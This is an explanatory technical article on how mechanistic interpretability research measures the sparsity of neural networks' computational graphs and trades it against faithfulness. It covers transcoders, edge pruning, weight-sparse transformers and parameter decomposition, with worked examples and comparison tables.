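# Measuring how sparse a neural network's computational graph is, and what that sparsity costs in faithfulness

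## The graph of a decomposition and the two quantities being traded

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail for a person to follow the steps. Researchers usually start with a decomposition, which splits the network's activations (the numbers it computes on an input) or its weights (the numbers set by training) into parts that they can study separately. They then draw a computational graph whose nodes are the parts and whose edges are the direct influences between them. A circuit is the portion of that graph they keep to explain one behaviour, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark.

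The full graph of even a small language model is too big to read. Removing nodes and edges, which researchers call pruning, makes it readable, but the smaller graph usually reproduces the network less well. Researchers therefore measure both the graph's size and its faithfulness to the network. Each quantity has several definitions, so two papers can both report a sparse, faithful circuit and mean different things.

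### Where the nodes come from

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as moving information between positions and MLPs as processing it within a position. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the vector at any point is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier sublayers added. This makes a graph possible, because a researcher can split the input to a later part of the model into contributions from earlier parts.

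An MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. They are the obvious candidates for nodes, but researchers often build other nodes because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as the suspected cause, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons has to spread each concept across many neurons.

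A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, or features:

$$s = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $s$ holds one activation per feature, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The vector $s$ is much longer than $x$, often with tens of thousands of entries, but nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Training achieves this either by penalizing the magnitude of $s$ or by keeping only its $k$ largest entries. L0 is the number of non-zero entries.

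A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes an MLP's input and tries to produce that MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP altogether. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show what this buys. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $i'$ in a later one, at the same position, is

$$z_i \,\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\right)$$

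where $z_i$ is the first feature's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ is the direction it writes and $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}$ is the direction the second feature reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. Between SAE features on either side of an MLP, by contrast, the influence runs through all the MLP's neurons, and its strength changes from input to input. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea: each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

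Nodes can also come from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of parameter subcomponents plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network estimates which subcomponents are unnecessary on a given input, and the rest count as active.

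These choices greatly affect the size of the graph. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), circuits made of MLP activations (the neurons, after the nonlinear function) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs in the same network, averaged over four tasks. A learned feature is also not necessarily a better node than a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the features active in late layers were close to copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's own Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Some nodes in a transcoder graph may therefore reflect the transcoder's training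 more than the network.

### Edges and ablation

An edge is a direct influence of one node on another, but papers define influence differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an edge is a single non-zero weight between nodes as small as individual neurons, and it exists regardless of the input. Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which each describe a single prompt. The edge weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target with respect to that activation, with the attention patterns held fixed. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), an edge stands for all the information that flows between two nodes, and a node is typically a whole attention head or MLP, which might contain a hundred single-weight edges.

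Researchers test whether a node or edge matters by ablating it, which means replacing its value and seeing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the average value over many inputs, or the value that the node or edge takes on some other input. The third option uses only values that the model really produces there, but the other input then helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues give the example of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the other input swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, which is easier to explain than producing the right name at all.

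Gao and colleagues ran into a related problem. Both prompts in each of their pairs used the same variable name, so swapping values between the prompts left the name unchanged, and the part of the circuit that copied the name looked irrelevant. They substituted averages instead, which gave more complete circuits but can push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

Researchers prune a network by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit at once. They then check that the behaviour survives, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce it. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary.

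### Few active features, many edges

Sparse activations don't guarantee a sparse graph. If we put one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and each keeps its 32 largest activations, then on any token there are $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ possible edges between the active input and output features.

Let $d_j$ be the direction that input feature $j$ contributes, $e_i$ the direction that output feature $i$ reads, and $J$ the MLP's Jacobian on this input. The influence of feature $j$ on feature $i$ is then $e_i^\top J\, d_j$. This is zero only if the MLP's response to $d_j$ is orthogonal to $e_i$, and nothing in ordinary SAE training encourages that. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) work through this set-up with $k = 32$ in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They describe the graph between ordinary SAEs as dense and add a penalty on the Jacobian to make it sparser.

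Suppose L0 is 32 on both the input and output sides of an MLP. The graph has 96 edges if each of the 32 output features depends on three input features, and 1,024 if each depends on all 32. Reporting only L0 hides this difference, which matters to anyone trying to understand how the MLP computes its output.

The problem grows with the number of layers and tokens. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and their attribution graphs can have millions of edges on short prompts. This is roughly what one would expect, since a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features, which make about four million ordered pairs. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token, which rules out about three quarters of the pairs and leaves about a million.

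There are four common measures of how sparse a graph is, and they answer different questions:

- Nodes or edges left after pruning: how much of this graph can one remove before the output changes by more than a chosen amount?
- Jacobian mass, meaning how much of the Jacobian lies in a few large entries: how many of the possible influences across a layer are strong?
- Active components per input, or L0: how many parts does the decomposition use on one input?
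- Circuit size per task: how many nodes or edges does it take to perform one behaviour across a whole set of prompts?

### Three things called faithfulness

The second quantity, faithfulness, is also defined inconsistently. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers often define it ad hoc, and Dunefsky and colleagues use the word for two different numbers in the same paper. One is reconstruction error, the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The other is based on downstream loss. They replace the MLP with the transcoder and measure how much worse the whole model becomes at predicting the next token.

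These can come apart, since later layers don't rely equally on every direction in the residual stream. A small error in a direction that they use heavily can be costly, while a large error in a direction that they ignore costs nothing. Errors also pile up when substitutes replace many layers at once. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, which sounds respectable. With the transcoder in place of all the MLPs, the model's top prediction matched the original on only half of the test prompts. (The test was a fairly hard one, restricted to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

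Neither number measures whether the graph computes the answer the way the network does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this third property mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in order and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. In each prompt's attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes, so the corrected model's output matches the original exactly. Its mechanism may still differ, so they perturb both models and compare the effects.

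This matters for the trade-off because the wrong mechanism can be smaller than the right one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the model's behaviour. A graph like that can score well on both size and loss. Braun and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. This seems right, because a graph that gets the output badly wrong is missing something, but a correct output may still come from a different mechanism.

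### Reading a Pareto frontier

Once a researcher has chosen a measure of size and a measure of loss, each pruned graph becomes a point on a plot. Suppose that five attempts at explaining the same network give these invented results, where added loss is the increase in prediction loss when the graph replaces the network:

| Graph | Edges kept | Added loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 50 | 0.60 |
| B | 100 | 0.35 |
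| C | 150 | 0.40 |
| D | 300 | 0.12 |
| E | 400 | 0.20 |

Graph C is worse than B on both measures, with more edges and a higher loss, so B dominates C. D dominates E in the same way. The remaining graphs, A, B and D, form the Pareto frontier. Moving from any of them to another improves one quantity and worsens the other, so the choice among them depends on what the graph is for. Someone who wants a diagram they can read in an afternoon might choose A, while someone who needs to predict the network's outputs might choose D.

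A measured frontier also depends on the search that produced it. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept varying shares of the edges in 13 language models and compared each reduced model's output with the original. In one of these models, OLMo2-7B, the error fell roughly linearly as the share of edges grew, with no point at which a small graph suddenly became good enough. They take this as evidence that computation in such models is generally dense. However, they selected edges by the size of the vector each one carries, which avoids ablating edges individually. A better rule might find smaller graphs with the same error, so the curve is only an upper bound on the graph size needed for a given error.

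### One network or many

All five graphs in the table describe a single fixed network, and the loss measures how inaccurate the explanation is. A second type of plot looks almost identical but compares several networks, some trained with a stronger push towards sparsity than others. Each point shows the size of one network's circuits and that network's own loss as a language model. These networks trade capability for sparsity, so one at the sparse end may be a poor language model even if its small circuits describe it accurately.

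Gao and colleagues plot two curves. For the first, they take a given model, vary the acceptable task loss, and find the smallest circuit that reaches it. For the second, they fix the acceptable task loss and compare models trained to different degrees of weight sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the second curve a capability-interpretability frontier and notes that larger models can shift it outward, giving smaller circuits at the same performance. Larger models don't shift the first curve in this way, because the network is fixed and only the explanation can improve.

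A circuit found in a sparse network, however small and accurate, explains that network and may not explain the ordinary one it came from. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the attention of existing models sparse, and compares the most important attention heads in GPT-2 before and after this training on two standard tasks. Only about 40–50% of them were the same, so the training had reorganised the computation as well as making it sparser. Using the new model's circuit to explain the original would require separate evidence that the two models compute the behaviour in the same way.

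## Counting the nodes and edges left after pruning for a task

The simplest way to measure a circuit is to delete as much of the network as possible while it can still perform a task, then count what is left. The usual procedure is:

1. Define a task and a loss. The task is a set of prompts with known answers, such as Python snippets where the next token has to close a string. The loss is usually the cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer) or a measure of how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full network's.
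2. Choose the units to delete, such as attention heads, neurons, transcoder features or single connections.
3. Score every unit by its importance to the task, or train a mask that marks each unit as kept or deleted.
4. Ablate the deleted units, and look for the smallest set of kept units that meets a target loss.
5. Count the nodes or edges in that set.
6. Do the same for other tasks and average the counts.

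If we have a ranking of the units, step 4 is easy to write down. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use

$$k^* = \min\{k : \mathcal{L}(C_k) \le \tau\}$$

where $C_k$ keeps the $k$ highest-ranked units and ablates the rest, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that results and $\tau$ is the target.

A stricter target gives a larger circuit, and it can also change which of two networks looks simpler. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict steps in short logic proofs, and compared three groups that had different training before a final stage of reinforcement learning. The groups' order by circuit size changed when the target went from 0.04 to 0.08. It's therefore safer to report sizes at several targets than at one. (The CPR and CMD scores in the MIB benchmark avoid the choice by averaging over many circuit sizes.)

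### Scoring units one at a time or learning a mask

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible circuits, which is too many to test individually. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) searches greedily instead. It removes one edge at a time, measures the effect on the output, and leaves the edge out if the effect is below a threshold. The number of steps grows with the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges even when each node is a whole attention head or MLP.

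Attribution is much cheaper. Let $a_u$ be the value of unit $u$ and $\tilde a_u$ the value that would replace it. The change in loss from the replacement is approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (\tilde a_u - a_u)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_u}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every unit, so a researcher can rank all the units with roughly the compute of a few model runs. However, the formula assumes that the loss changes linearly over the whole replacement, and it scores each unit with all the others still in place. Suppose two neurons each supply a variable's name, and either is enough. Deleting just one barely affects the loss, so both may get low scores, and a circuit built from the top of the ranking may contain neither.

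A learned mask avoids this problem by choosing the units together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The component at the receiving end gets

$$z\,y + (1 - z)\,\tilde y$$

where $y$ is the sender's output on the prompt and $\tilde y$ is its output on a corrupted prompt, for example the same sentence with a different name. Training adjusts all the $z$ values at once. It pushes the share of kept edges down towards a target while keeping the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. At the end, each $z$ becomes 0 or 1.

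Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Across 30 sentence templates, their circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's at the same KL divergence. In CodeLlama-13B, 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550, were enough to match the full model on a task about Boolean expressions. They also pruned two tiny transformers compiled from known programs and recovered the true circuit exactly in both. This last test is the most reassuring because it checks the circuit itself as well as its output.

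Better search methods keep finding smaller circuits. *Faithful Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision Transformers* (2026) introduces a method for image models that finds circuits up to 10 times sparser than those from earlier approaches. Comparing the circuit sizes of two networks is therefore fair only if the same search method works about equally well on both.

The rule for breaking ties can affect claims about which parts a circuit contains. Sheng and Fu listed the ten most-used attention heads in the circuits of a dense model and a sparse one, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result averaged 0.67 when ties went to the head that came first in the model's numbering, and 0.03 when they broke ties at random.

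### Gao and colleagues' edge count

Gao and colleagues made the most developed use of this procedure, to find out whether a network with few connections would have smaller circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

The nodes are as small as the architecture allows. A node can be a single neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a sublayer's read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. Each non-zero weight counts as an edge. The smallest possible MLP circuit therefore has three nodes (a read from one channel, a neuron and a write to one channel) and two edges.

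They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model has to predict `.add` or `+=` when the variable appears again. Others involve counting nested brackets or telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop.

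The goal of pruning is to find the smallest circuit for each task with a cross-entropy of 0.15. If the loss is in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), this corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$ on the right token. Guessing evenly between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

The pruning itself uses one mask parameter $\tau_i$ per node, which stays between $-1$ and 1. With $H$ as the step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the node's activation $x_i$ becomes

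$$\tilde x_i = H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar x_i$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so the result is one circuit for the whole task.

Training minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for each kept node:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative there is zero and ordinary gradient descent would never move a node in or out of the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore use the real step function when they run the model, but substitute the derivative of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when they compute gradients. The substitute gradient is biased, but it gives a direction in which to adjust each $\tau_i$. After training, they search for the number of nodes that meets the target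 loss exactly.

This takes a lot of tuning. They run 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, and report that the early ones usually give poor results. They also rescale and shift each pruned model's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities), though they say they aren't sure this is principled. The rescaling presumably makes the circuits smaller, since a circuit that favours the right token too weakly can then still reach the target loss. With this setup, learned masks produced far smaller circuits than attribution scores at every target loss they tried.

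The method deletes nodes but the main metric counts edges, so any non-zero weight between two surviving nodes is counted, even if it does nothing for the task. The pruning also leaves a few nodes that barely matter, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand in the circuits they studied closely. Both problems make the automatic counts too high. The edge count also treats tiny and huge weights equally, which a weighted count would avoid.

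### Averaging the counts across tasks

Gao and colleagues combine the tasks with a geometric mean. For edge counts $E_1, \dots, E_T$ on $T$ tasks, this is

$$\left(E_1 E_2 \cdots E_T\right)^{1/T}$$

Circuit sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the largest circuit. Halving a circuit's size changes the geometric mean by the same factor whether the circuit had 10 edges or 10,000. If one model's circuits are one-sixteenth the size of another's on every task, its geometric mean is also one-sixteenth as large.

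The cost is that very different models can get the same score, as in this invented example:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 370 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 702 |

Model C has five fewer edges than model B on the first task and 1,000 more on the third, but the geometric mean is the same for both. Someone who wanted to understand all three behaviours would have far more edges to examine in model C. If the hardest tasks matter most, as they might in a safety audit, the individual counts are more useful than the average.

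Averaging circuit sizes across tasks doesn't show how much the circuits overlap. Twenty circuits that share most of their nodes are easier to understand than twenty separate ones of the same size. If no circuit for a task meets the target loss, the task has no size to average, so the researcher has to decide whether to leave it out or assign it a large value.

### Results for weight-sparse transformers

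Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Without this match in pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits might have been smaller simply because it was a worse language model.

The string-closing circuit is the clearest example. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps:

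- In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening quotation mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

The four main components are the two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. A component with few other connections probably has few other functions. Gao and colleagues take the ratio of used edges to total edges as a sign that one could find the circuit by following edges, without starting from a task.

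The nine-edge circuit is one of Gao and colleagues' easiest cases. They chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. The circuit-size axis in one of their plots is marked from 256 to 65,536, so nine edges is far from typical. They draw the bracket-counting circuit with seven nodes and four edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the drawing omits 59 further channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without task-specific data.

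The bracket circuit led to a successful prediction about the full, unpruned model. The circuit detects nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the context, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The full model did start closing nested lists wrongly as they got longer, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary, and found that ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. This is good evidence that the nodes matter, although Drori argued in 2026 that circuits pruned this way may still be unfaithful.

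Several settings affect where a model lands relative to the capability-interpretability frontier of pretraining loss against circuit size:

- Reducing the weight L0, the number of non-zero weights, while keeping the total number of parameters fixed gives smaller circuits and a higher loss. This moves along the frontier.
- Making the model wider improves the frontier itself. If the weight L0 stays fixed, the wider model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits.
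- Making activations sparser helps at first, then makes the trade-off worse.
- Training on more data lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

The effect of width makes sense because a wider network has more places to put the same number of non-zero weights. It can therefore represent anything the narrower one can, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

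In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get sparse connections without that much computation. They approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each unit reads through one column of $A$ and writes through one row of $B$, and its edges are the non-zero entries in that column and row. They rank the units by attribution and keep the top $k$.

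They applied this to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned the non-zero entries, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. The two models had about the same number of non-zero weights and almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45), but the factorised model needed under 1% of the training data. Circuit sizes were broadly similar on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the procedure had failed to find the parts that mattered. This failure may be due more to attribution than to sparse training, since attribution did much worse than learned masks in Gao and colleagues' own comparison.

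### Fewer edges without fewer nodes

A circuit can have fewer edges because it has fewer nodes or because its nodes have fewer connections. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues ran a control in which they split one of GPT-2 Small's MLP output matrices exactly into units. They used standard factorisations, whose units connect to almost every input and output of the matrix. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so one such unit can have 3,840 edges. Circuits built from these units needed more edges than circuits from the sparse version to reach the same task performance, so splitting the matrix into units was not enough by itself to produce the lower edge count.

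Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, asks whether the resulting reduction in edges makes a network easier to understand. Zhang took DeiT-III, a trained vision transformer that classifies photographs, and removed up to 90% of its weights. The weights removed were those with the smallest size multiplied by typical input size. Zhang then fine-tuned the model for two epochs. Most of the analysis uses the version with 70% of the weights removed, which classified 80.4% of test images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the original. For each of 100 image categories, Zhang used learned masks like Gao and colleagues' to find a circuit that separates the category from everything else.

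| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edges in circuit | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Nodes in circuit | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Circuit accuracy | 89.1% | 89.6% |

The sparse model's circuits have 2.5 times fewer edges and a larger share of the nodes. Zhang points out that the drop in edges partly reflects the weights that pruning had already removed. The edge percentages appear to be shares of the original network's weights, since on that reading they track the node shares closely at every level of sparsity. Only 30% of the weights survive in the sparse model, so its circuits would use about 43% of the remaining weights ($12.9 / 30$), compared with 32% in the dense model. This would mean that the circuits have fewer edges only because the whole network has fewer weights.

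Counting edges instead of nodes reverses which model gets the higher overall score in the paper. Zhang defines this score, circuit quality, as relative accuracy multiplied by the share of nodes removed, and reports 0.60 for the dense model and 0.78 for the sparse one. Those values match the edge shares in the table. Using the node shares, as the written formula requires, gives about 0.63 for the dense model and 0.52 for the sparse one.

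Zhang also compared circuits matched on $\kappa$, a measure of agreement with the full model that corrects for chance. The sparse model's circuits contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more of the nodes than the dense model's, depending on the type of fine-tuning. This gap is much smaller than the 12.6 points in the table, but there was still no sign that pruning made the circuits smaller.

Zhang also looked for gains in interpretability that counting nodes and edges wouldn't show. The measures included how well individual neurons distinguish image categories, how many categories each neuron responds to, whether SAE features do better on the same tests, and whether maps of the important pixels predict the model's behaviour. None improved consistently with sparsity. Fine-tuning the dense model changed its neurons' ability to distinguish categories more than pruning did, so in a simple before-and-after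 comparison, the effects of extra training could have been mistaken for effects of sparsity.

These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues'. Zhang removed 70% of the weights from a model already trained on photographs, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs on code, with up to 99.9% of the weights at zero from the start. Zhang's study does show that an edge count can fall substantially without the network becoming easier to understand by any of the other measures.

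### Whether single edges have a meaning

Counting edges is most useful if a person can understand each edge. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test this one weight at a time, on ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They set a weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python rules meant to describe when the weight matters. One rule, for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, is that the current token is `import` or `from`.

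To score a rule $f$, they delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and see how much of the damage disappears:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The inverse is the recovery calculated for the opposite rule. A rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

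Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, so the weight passes. A rule that picked half of all positions at random would score about 0.5. Rules that apply to more than half of the text don't count, because a rule that always applied would give full recovery without explaining what the weight does.

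A rule might also fit quirks of the passages it came from, so the strictest test scores it on ten new samples of text and requires a reliably high average. The four models did very differently:

| Model | Weights passing on the original text | Weights passing the strictest test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
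| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights in MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives a more generous range of 12 to 31% for sparse models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and were both trained on simple stories. The sparse model's rate is about six times higher. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

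Part of the gap may arise because deleting one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes any score noisy. Sparse models have more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also restrict the rules to nearby tokens, so a weight that tracks meaning or long-range structure would fail even if its role were simple. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored $-0.98$ when limited to the current token and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

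A passing score also has limited meaning, because the rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, with separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. Those rules are more informative than the label "detects numbers", but explaining the neuron would still require showing how the nine inputs combine.

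## Measuring the graph on a single input: active components and attributed edges

A circuit for a task has to work on every prompt in the task's dataset, so it can contain parts that many of the prompts don't need. Researchers can instead count the parts a network uses on a single input. This doesn't require defining a task, so they can average the count over ordinary text. The count is also closer to the number of parts a person has to examine to follow a single prediction.

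### Active features at each position

For a transcoder, the usual count is L0 per position. If $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, then

$$L_0 = \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i^\ell \neq 0]$$

averaged over many positions. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for the largest cross-layer transcoder on their 18-layer model, and 235 for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable Anthropic model.

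L0 depends on how strongly training penalises active features, so Haiku's higher L0 doesn't mean that it uses 2.7 times as many concepts. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. The Haiku transcoder also had about twice the reconstruction error, 21.7% against 11.5%. Because L0 is partly a training choice, it is only informative about the network when reported with the reconstruction error.

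The measured L0 can also differ from the intended one. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, with a target of 360 active features per token. Two of them keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token, so they match the target exactly. The third uses JumpReLU, which keeps any activation above a learned threshold, with a penalty to keep the number of active features down. The penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target, and this transcoder ended up with an L0 of 452. The fourth fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens during training. Inference has no such batch, so it uses fixed thresholds instead. These were too high and left an average of 289 active features per token.

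L0 also leaves out features whose inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which helps explain why the model answers some questions and declines others. The suppressed features don't count toward L0 and are missing from the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

### Causal importance of parameter subcomponents

A parameter subcomponent has the form $\vec U_c \vec V_c^\top$. Its activation depends on the inner product of $\vec V_c$ with the layer's input, which is rarely exactly zero, so counting non-zero values would include almost everything. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define "active" by ablation instead. On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, which limits how much of it one can remove:

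$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, \vec U_c \vec V_c^\top$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The importances are correct if the network gives about the same output with $W'$ as with its original weights, whatever the values of $r_c$. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ must keep its full size, one with $g_c = 0.3$ can lose up to 70% of it, and one with $g_c = 0$ can lose any amount, up to all of it.

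The words "whatever the values" make this definition strict. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would count neither as important.

There are infinitely many values of $r_c$ to check, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw them at random during training. A separate small network predicts the importances. If its only goal were to keep the output unchanged, it could predict $g_c = 1$ for everything, since the masks would then never remove anything. They therefore add a minimality penalty,

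$$\sum_c |g_c|^p, \qquad p > 0,$$

which pushes every importance towards zero. Only the subcomponents that the output really needs should keep high values.

Training can still merge unrelated subcomponents under this penalty. Braun and colleagues give a theoretical example with 64 small circuits, of which only one is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the sum of the matrices within each group is still rank-one. Merging each group into one subcomponent leaves L0, the number of active subcomponents, unchanged, even though each merged subcomponent now implements eight different circuits.

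Braun and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is active. If a subcomponent is fully active on $n$ positions in a batch, its penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression totals about 277 for eight subcomponents active on 10 positions each and about 507 for a merged one active on all 80, so the penalty favors keeping them separate.

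Braun and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, adding masks found by searching for the most damaging ablations. They split its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. An average of 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, were active at any one position, meaning they had an importance above zero. About 45 of the active subcomponents were in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth.

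The count and the loss both depend on the importance at which a subcomponent counts as active:

| Subcomponents kept at each position | Prediction loss |
|---|---:|
| Original network | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

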